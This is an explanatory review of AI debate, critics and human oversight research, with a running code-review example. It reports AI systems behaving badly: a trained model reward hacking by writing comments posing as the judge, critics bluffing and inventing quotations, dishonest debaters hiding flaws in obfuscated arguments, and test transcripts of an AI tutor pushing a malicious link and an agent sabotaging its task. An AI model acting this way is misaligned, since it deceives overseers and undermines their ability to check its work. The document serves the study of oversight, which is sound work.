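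In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe how a debate between AIs could work for a large pull request. One AI writes the code, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for some input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. Its opponent disputes one step, which calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere). The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the pull request.

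### Checking one step in a million

*Cross-examination* is the simplest version of this idea to analyze. Suppose a long calculation would settle a yes-or-no question. Everyone agrees beforehand on the steps, each of which combines two earlier values by a simple rule, such as "true if both are true". One AI, Alice, writes down the result of every step. Another, Bob, either accepts her work or points to one step whose result does not follow from the two values it combines. The judge checks only that step.

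The honest AI can always win. If Alice has done every step correctly, any accusation Bob makes will fail. Correct steps lead to the correct answer, so if her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can point to it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read, measured in bits (single yes-or-no symbols). She needs log₂(size) bits to learn which step Bob is pointing to, where the size is the number of steps. She then reads three more, for the result Alice gave and the two values it came from:

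bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(size) + 3

For a million steps, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, so the judge reads 20 bits to find the step and 3 to check it, or 23 in all. For a billion steps, the judge would read 33 bits. No method of this kind can do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits.

The proof assumes that the judge decides the single step correctly. That is reasonable when the step is a line of logic, but much less so when it is a disputed judgment. Even a very low error rate can be dangerous. If the judge would get one step in 10,000 wrong, a calculation of a million steps contains about 100 that she would misjudge, and a dishonest Bob needs only one of them. If he can predict her mistakes, she could be wrong on nearly every step he chooses, even though she would be right on 99.99% of steps chosen at random.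 *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites theoretical work that found that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination also requires Bob to find Alice's mistake. He can always do this in the 2026 proof, which gives both AIs unlimited computing power, but real systems have limited computing power. In the 2018 example about counting primes, Bob can tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted only if he can count the primes himself.

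In 2020, Beth Barnes described the resulting problem, the *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims so difficult that the opponent cannot tell which one is false, even if both debaters know that one is. Suppose Alice defends the refund code with 1,000 claims, one of them false. If Bob has to guess, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The judge cannot tell Alice's argument from a sound one, because nobody can point to a mistake in either. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments.

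One earlier solution was to make Alice write an argument so complete that a person could check any part of it directly. For a pull request, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. This gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

The 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, gives Bob an easier job. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with about as much computation as Alice.

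Low estimates could also defeat a true argument. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities are slightly wrong. An argument that depends on all forty files being correct is fragile, because one bad file can overturn it. Many overlapping tests would serve her better, since the case for the code would not rest on any single test. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which is usually safer than accepting a false one. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

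*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob can either dispute one of them or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he will catch her at least a quarter of the time. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported her, a single false description could have reversed the result, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him object that such an argument is too sensitive.

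Bob is less likely to find the falsehood in a deeper argument. If Alice has to defend her description of each paper with a similar split, and each part of that with another, his chance of following the falsehood all the way down is about 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. The AIs would have to repeat the debate about 190 times to catch her with 95% probability, and a person would have to judge the last claim each time. Those 190 judgments are still far less work than checking all 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom.

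Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does, which is a stronger guarantee than the 2025 protocol offered. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions. All these proofs assume that the person answers the final, smallest questions correctly.

### Experiments that hid the text

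Experiments with human judges have tested a looser kind of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and decides which answer is right. Most of these experiments created an *information gap*, the part of the capability gap that exists because the AI has seen material the overseer has not. They took their questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories that Pang and colleagues built.

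The first attempts let judges see the story but gave them little time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about it. Some saw only the story, some also saw short quotations that writers had chosen to support each answer, and some saw the quotations plus a written argument for each answer. The quotations made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. People who said they had read the quotations did better than those who said they had not, but there was no such difference for the arguments.

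The arguments might have failed because neither side answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding rebuttals. They also selected better judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 72.2% of the time when they saw quotations, arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% when they saw only quotations. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that rebuttals helped.

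Debate looked much better once researchers hid the story completely from the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, mostly members of a university debate team. Two debaters who had the story argued for opposing answers and could show the judge short, software-verified quotations from it. In consultancy, a single person with the story argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. They also tried GPT-4 as debater and as consultant. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made a similar comparison with a newer model and 21 trained human judges.

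| Who argued | Judge without help | Judge with consultant | Judge with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The "about 50%" reflects how unsure the 2023 judges said they were before they began. Khan and colleagues measured their 60% by asking people to answer without any help. For people who could read the story, they used a figure of 89% from Pang and colleagues. With that figure, debate closed 28 of 29 points, or 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so readers would probably have scored above 89%. If they had scored 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap.

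In 2023, GPT-4 was a poor debater that kept repeating quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at lying, so judges did better with a GPT-4 consultant than with a human one. Khan and colleagues got stronger debates by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. In their tests, AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

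The human debates of 2023 also offer some evidence that an opponent may help by showing judges better-chosen text. Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though they saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). In 52% of the cases where judges went wrong after consultancy, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent with access to the story could have quoted that evidence.

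Michael and colleagues also examined the debates that ended in wrong verdicts. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and a more capable debater might have done better. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. Some had both problems. In a quarter, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round could prevent that mistake, but rules could not make a judge notice a good argument.

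These results are stronger evidence that debate helps people who lack a text than that it is better than asking one AI. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time is probably easy to beat. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell.

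### Experiments that hid nothing

A judge may have all the material and still lack the skill to use it. Kenton and colleagues tested debate with AI models as judges, most of them weaker than the debaters, on nine sets of questions covering reading, science, mathematics, logic and images. When only the debaters could see a text, debate made the judge more accurate than when it answered alone, but no more accurate than when it could read the text itself. When nothing was hidden, debate helped a weaker judge slightly or not at all.

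The results were more encouraging when the AI chose which answer to defend. A consultant convinced judges just as easily whether its choice was right or wrong. With debate, judges were slightly worse at accepting correct choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones, a trade-off that an overseer who wants to catch errors might accept. However, the judges were AI models from 2024 or earlier, and people may respond differently.

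In October 2026, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues reported an experiment with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People recruited online chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words, and chose again. The debaters could not quote from a text hidden from the judges, although they presumably knew more about the subject. The study involved 507 people across five experiments, so its individual results came from much smaller groups.

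Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a change unlikely to be due to chance. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to hold a false general belief about the technology. The percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. Debate clearly improved on people's first answers, but their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's.

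The comparison with simply deferring to an AI is even less favorable. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, was right about 85% of the time on these statements before it read any debate. People would have done far better by copying its answers. But an overseer may want a debate because she does not trust the AI, and a high score on questions about technology would not settle whether she should trust it.

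Several judges did better than one. When people read the same debate and voted, with more confident people's votes counting for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate test, people who had read the debate gained nothing more from discussing it with others.

The failure of consultancy is consistent with *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which AIs argued for one side of a question. When people were unsure, the AIs were just as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. When people were already confident of the truth, false claims were less persuasive than true ones. An overseer who consults an AI because she is unsure would therefore get little protection from her own sense of what is convincing.

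### When a critic helps

An overseer may not need a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI answer a programming problem or a logic puzzle and another choose whether to agree with the answer or criticize it. A weaker AI then judged whether the answer was correct. Because the critic could agree, it never had to defend a position it thought was wrong, unlike a debater assigned a side.

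Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

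The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This adds a condition to Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than production, because a critic also has to find something the judge would have missed. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that advantage did not predict whether the critic would help.

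The judges in the successful pairings also checked what the critic said, while those in the other two mostly summarized it. One of the latter had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the answering AI, but in only 16% to 31% when it also heard from a critic. Those two pairings had both a weak critic and a passive judge, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

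The billing company could run the same check before buying a critic. It would test the critic and the reviewer separately on old changes to the refund code, then see whether the reviewer investigates the critic's reports or just repeats them. If the critic does no better than the reviewer, its reports will probably add work without improving her verdicts.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, released in 2024, was an early AI critic for code. Elasky and colleagues cite it among work showing that AI critiques help people find flaws in code and summaries, though even a good critic can report problems that do not exist.

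Suppose that 10 of 100 code changes are faulty, and a critic flags 8 of these along with 18 of the 90 sound ones. The reviewer receives 26 reports, and 18 of them (69%) are false. If she can check each in five minutes, she will find eight faults in a little over two hours, so the critic is well worth having. If she can't check them, she can either block all 26 changes, including the 18 sound ones, or start ignoring a critic that is usually wrong. The critic's value therefore depends on whether its reports include something she can verify, such as an order for which the code pays the wrong refund.

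### What happens when AIs train against a judge

Debate's inventors intended it mainly for training AI systems, and training puts much more pressure on the judge. A model that earns a reward whenever the judge approves its answer can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge, and withheld the correct answers from training so they could use them to measure the model's progress.

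Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's answers got worse. The model learned to add comments written as if by the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticize solutions, and received more reward as a critic when the judge rejected those solutions. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model largely kept the accuracy it had gained.

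At its best, the model answered 74.7% of new problems correctly with debate training and 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers themselves produced 77.3%. By the usual formula, debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. That is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse as training continued. Where no answer key exists, a company cannot tell when to stop training, so a method that remains stable is worth more than one with a slightly higher peak.

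The critics were not particularly honest. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, which left less room to explain subtle mistakes. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, critics bluffed and invented quotations from the solutions they were criticizing. Letting the first AI reply offset some of the damage. A reply may therefore be useful in training with a weak judge, even though it added almost nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

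In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics. A critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. The researchers suspect that critiques changed the judge's verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them, so a better critic might have made little difference.

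### How much of the benefit is information

In the experiments with hidden stories, roughly two thirds of the judges' improvement came from access to a single consultant that had the story and was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues' judges improved by 18 points with a consultant and by another 10 with a debate. In the human debates of 2023, the corresponding gains were about 24 and 10 points.

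That part probably came almost entirely from information. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the consultant had no hidden text to quote and consultancy did not help people, so one-sided argument seems to be of little use by itself. The remaining third may also come partly from information, because an opponent supplies the quotation that a dishonest consultant leaves out. The rest may come from help with weighing the evidence, but we cannot tell how much from these experiments, because the main tests with people by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues did not include a group that saw both sides' quotations without the arguments.

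Two thirds is therefore a rough lower estimate for questions about hidden stories. It does not apply to tasks where the judge has all the information but lacks skill. A critic can still help with those tasks by pointing out a mistake the judge would have missed, as happened in three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested. Those tests used AI judges and problems with definite answers.

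The billing reviewer is somewhere between these situations. She can open all forty files but has no time to read them. The crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with a story were similarly short of time, and quotations helped them but arguments did not. The company could give one group of reviewers the lines of code that two opposing AIs select as most important, and give another group the same lines with the AIs' arguments. If both groups do equally well, the company can drop the debate and use a tool that finds the right lines. If the group with arguments does better, reviewers have trouble understanding the relevant code even when they can see it.

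## Testing whether the assisted reviewer catches the AI's mistakes

The billing company employs the reviewer to catch the AI's incorrect changes, whichever of these tools it buys. Her average accuracy is a poor measure of how well she does this, because it can rise while she catches fewer of them.

### Scoring the AI's right and wrong answers separately

In the earlier example, the AI judged 75 of 100 changes correctly, and summaries written by the same AI raised the reviewer's score from 60 to 72. The picture changes when the company splits her verdicts by whether the AI was right:

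| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with summaries | Someone who copies the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right (75 changes) | 67% | 91% | 100% |
| Correct when the AI is wrong (25 changes) | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Correct overall | 60% | 72% | 75% |

The summaries made her more like someone who copies the AI. A tool that helped her oversee the AI would make her more accurate when the AI is wrong.

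A reviewer can get a high overall score by copying the AI, because the AI is usually right. Here, a point gained on the changes the AI gets right counts three times as much as a point lost on the changes it gets wrong. The imbalance grows as the AI improves. If the AI were right on 95 changes in 100, a reviewer who went from catching 40% of its errors to catching none would lose only two points overall.

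A better AI also leaves fewer errors to test her on. Even with 25 errors, the margin is about 19 points either side of her 40%, and the company would learn almost nothing from five. The company should add extra changes that the AI got wrong, then weight the two rates by how often the AI errs in ordinary work. But reviewers who notice the AI failing unusually often may trust it less than usual, and so do better in the test than at work.

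### Help with the questions an AI is least sure of

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues reported a test that separates the two groups. Their questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. For the deception questions, people read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and said whether its behavior was suspicious. GPT-5-mini answered every question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. At least three people recruited online also answered each question.

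On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a rule that always chose correctly between their answers would have scored about 78%. The best rule found scored 69.3%, only four more correct answers than the AI alone, and the study was much too small to rule out luck. Participants could also search the web and consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so the human score does not measure unaided human performance.

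Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed one group of people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the questions the AI had right and from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it had wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. About two thirds of the improvement came from the questions the AI had right, although these made up only 38% of the total.

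When the AI was wrong, people chose one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but on average these people did no worse than people without help, so the advice was more unhelpful than harmful. Few people could answer those questions alone, so wrong advice could not have lowered their scores much. The uncertainty ranges around the two gains also overlap, so the contrast between them is suggestive at best.

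Another group tried *subtask delegation*. The AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest, about a fifth, to a person. It then combined the answers. The results depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Number | Majority of people alone | AI alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
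| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Deception | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

The gain on facts is only two questions. On the stories, the AI left almost nothing for people to answer, and the result only matched the AI's score on its own, so this gain is weak evidence about human review. The complete failure on deception is much harder to attribute to chance.

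One of the deception transcripts shows what went wrong. An AI tutor was discussing gardening with a user while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The billing company could make the same mistake by having an AI split up a review of the refund code. Reviewers might check that every function returns the correct amount but never ask whether store credit is an acceptable refund.

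### Help across a wider range of questions

Shi and colleagues followed in October 2026 with a larger study, in which 416 people answered 3,957 questions. These included whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

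People without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65.3%. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0%. On seven of the eight sets of questions, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than a second AI, Gemini 3 Flash, did, even though Gemini was more accurate than people overall. Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions.

The researchers tested two kinds of help. Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without stating its confidence. Gemini provided a form of subtask delegation in which people could edit its answers.

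| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change when that AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy when that AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With Sonnet's candidate answers, even a perfect rule for choosing between the person's answer and Sonnet's would have scored only about 72%, down from 78%. People with help also approved more of the unsafe plans among the detailed robot plans. Their accuracy on these unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

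Xu and colleagues did not find this drop, perhaps because they offered help only where the AI was unsure. Shi and colleagues offered help on every question, including those where the AI was confidently wrong and unassisted people were often right.

Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. They also classified each question by an answer the AI gave separately, which was not always the advice people saw. On two of the eight sets, the AI had no web search when it advised people, which may also have affected the results. Candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points on one of these sets, and an AI with search might have lowered it much less. But the lack of search cannot explain the results on robot plans, which required no looking up.

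### Why people accept wrong answers

A person may accept a wrong answer because checking it takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and it passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

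In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than showing no route, because they took so much effort to follow. When the highlighting changed color after the route crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions.

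People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is not a fixed weakness, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If so, a hurried reviewer who gets no credit for finding faults would accept more of them, even if her judgment is good.

Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations, because a wrong route has to cross a wall somewhere and anyone can see it. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person working with an AI outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only if it lets the person verify the answer. They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation did this. The team outperformed both partners in all five cases where it did, but in only three of the other 24, and in those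 three people did just as well without the explanation.

This clean split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations. One of their five successes is the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, whose gains may have come partly from participants simply accepting the AI's answers. Still, the theory explains why so many explanations have failed. For example, when an AI judges a hotel review to be fake, a common kind of explanation highlights the words that most influenced that verdict. The highlighting may show how the AI reached its verdict, but a reader still cannot tell whether the review is fake.

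An explanation that doesn't help people check an answer can still persuade them. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. In one of Shi and colleagues' deception questions, an AI assistant had given a user an answer that made sense only if the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people without help recognized the statement about gender as deceptive. Sonnet argued both that the statement was truthful and that it was deceptive, and two of the three people who saw both arguments wrongly judged it truthful.

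*Anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little, may add to the problem. Xu and colleagues found that on some logic puzzles and science questions, people seemed to discount the AI's second suggestion even when it was correct. But order cannot be the whole explanation, because when Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's ranking, people still tended to choose the answer Sonnet had ranked first. When that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. Both sets had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Sonnet may have written more convincing reasons for the answer it ranked first.

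### Making people think before they see the advice

If people accept advice without thinking about it, a designer can try to make them think first. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

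Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Buçinca and colleagues analyzed the three versions as a group, and found no clear differences among them. People picked the right ingredient this often:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
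| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the meals the AI got wrong, immediate advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 points. Forcing recovered 19 of those points, but people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. The first row alone makes forcing look useless because people also seem to have followed correct advice less often with it. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

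Forcing had other drawbacks. Participants found those versions more complex, and they tended to give lower ratings to the designs with which they caught more errors. A company that lets reviewers choose their own tools may therefore end up with the tools that make reviewers least careful. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. The others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups got much better at identifying the ingredient to replace.

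Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to read a conversation and a document and write a correct reply. Those who wrote their own version before seeing the AI's relied on it less, but this did not offset the harm from the AI's false statements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites a test in which partial solutions, which leave the person to finish the work, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

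These tasks differ in how much a person can do alone. Someone who can recognize bread and rice has her own answer to compare with the AI's, but someone who has to predict violence may not, and writing down a guess first does not improve it. Forcing may therefore protect only the judgment people already have.

Recording the reviewer's verdict before she sees the AI's also lets the billing company count how often she changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. The company could also show her evidence, such as an order for which the code pays the wrong refund, without showing her the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach because it has worked in fact-checking.

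### Why the AI's confidence is a weak guide

The company could show the reviewer only the changes the AI is unsure about and let the AI decide the rest, instead of trying to improve how she responds to advice. This worked for the fact-checkers that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied. Shi and colleagues tried it in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever of the person and the AI did better alone.

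Some combinations did better. With all the test questions pooled, the best rule for combining Sonnet's answers with those of unassisted people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Choosing perfectly between their answers would have scored 79.1%, so the rule achieved about a twelfth of the possible gain.

For such a rule to work, the AI has to be less confident when it is wrong. One test is to pick at random a question it got right and a question it got wrong, and see how often it was more confident about the one it got right. A useless measure of confidence would score 50%. Shi and colleagues found 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. Xu and colleagues found about 80% for GPT-5-mini across their question types, but about 50% on deception with any of the 39 methods they used to estimate its confidence. In one set of transcripts, where an agent might be secretly sabotaging its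 task, the model was right only 59% of the time yet remained highly confident.

Adjusting the AI's confidence to match its record does not solve this. Suppose the billing company's AI is right on 59 changes out of 100 and reports 59% confidence in every one. Its confidence is accurate on average, but the company cannot use it to decide which changes need human review.

The person also has to do better than the AI where it is unsure, and often the question is hard for both. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and the majority answer among unassisted people was right 35.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which Sonnet gave different answers when asked repeatedly. Sonnet's uncertainty was a reason to ask a person about cultural customs, where only the people were right 33 times and only Sonnet was right 17 times, but not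 about reasoning puzzles, where only the people were right 11 times and only Sonnet was right 17 times.

A rule could instead assign questions by subject. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at noticing social manipulation, such as an assistant fishing for someone's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues gave a language model instructions based on patterns like these and had it assign each new question to a person or an AI. This scored about a point lower than using the AI for everything, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns learned from one set of tasks did not carry over to another.

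Help can also make it harder to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. People who received Gemini's subtasks became more confident, so a rule that compared their confidence with the AI's chose their answers more often, with no gain in accuracy.

Confidence-based routing misses the mistakes the AI makes confidently. In 39 cases involving unsafe robot plans, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer in every case. To find such mistakes, the billing company could send its reviewer a random sample of the changes the AI is confident about, without the AI's verdict. But if 2% of these are faulty and she catches 40% of the faults, reviewing 100 changes a month would turn up fewer than one fault a month on average, and it would take most of a year to tell whether the true fault rate was 2% or 4%. Planting known faults in the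 sample would show much sooner whether she can catch them.

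## Dividing judgment into noise, bias and missing knowledge

A reviewer who misses a planted fault in March may catch the same fault in June. With more time and a search program, the billing company's reviewer reached 80 correct verdicts in 100, ten fewer than the senior engineer, and the remaining gap was attributed to judgment. If part of that gap comes from inconsistency, the company may be able to close that part without teaching her anything.

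*Noise* is unpredictable variation, such as an overseer approving a change on Monday that she would have rejected on Thursday. *Bias* is consistent error in one direction, such as approving too readily. She may also make errors because of *missing knowledge*, when she doesn't know which facts matter or how much they matter.

### The lens model

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the *lens model*, which describes how people use clues they can observe to judge something they cannot. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates it with a study in which pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from biopsy slides. The features of a slide are the *cues*, and the outcome is how many months the patient lived. The study measured accuracy by *correlation*, which runs from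 −1 to 1 and is 0 when two sets of numbers are unrelated. The correlation between the ratings and survival was −0.001.

That figure alone does not reveal what went wrong. The slides may have contained no information about survival, or the pathologists may have relied on the wrong features, or they may have rated similar slides differently from one day to the next. To separate these explanations, researchers fit two formulas to the same cues. Each formula is a weighted sum. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the judge's ratings, and the *lens model equation* connects them to the judge's accuracy:

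r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| r_a (achievement) | Correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes |
| R_e (predictability) | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes |
| R_s (consistency) | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own judgments |
| G (knowledge) | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is 1 if the judge weights the cues correctly |
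| C (unmodeled knowledge) | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, which is above 0 if the judge has noticed something real that they miss |

Suppose the billing reviewer rates the risk of each change from its length, the share of its tests that the agent wrote, and whether it moves money. If G, R_e and R_s are all 0.8 and C is 0, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. With perfect consistency, it would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. With perfect knowledge as well, it would be 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. That is the highest accuracy these cues allow, but a search tool that supplied a new cue, such as whether the function duplicates another, could raise R_e.

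R_s is an imperfect measure of noise. A reviewer who rejects a change only if it both moves money and lacks tests might always give the same change the same verdict, but no weighted sum would reproduce her verdicts exactly, so her R_s would be below 1. If her rule is good, C will partly reflect that. To measure noise directly, someone has to show her the same change twice.

### Average values

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled almost 320,000 individual judgments on 259 tasks from 78 papers. The average judge had an accuracy of 0.55, with G at 0.81, R_s at 0.80, R_e at 0.79 and C at 0.05, so the reviewer in the example is close to typical. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.

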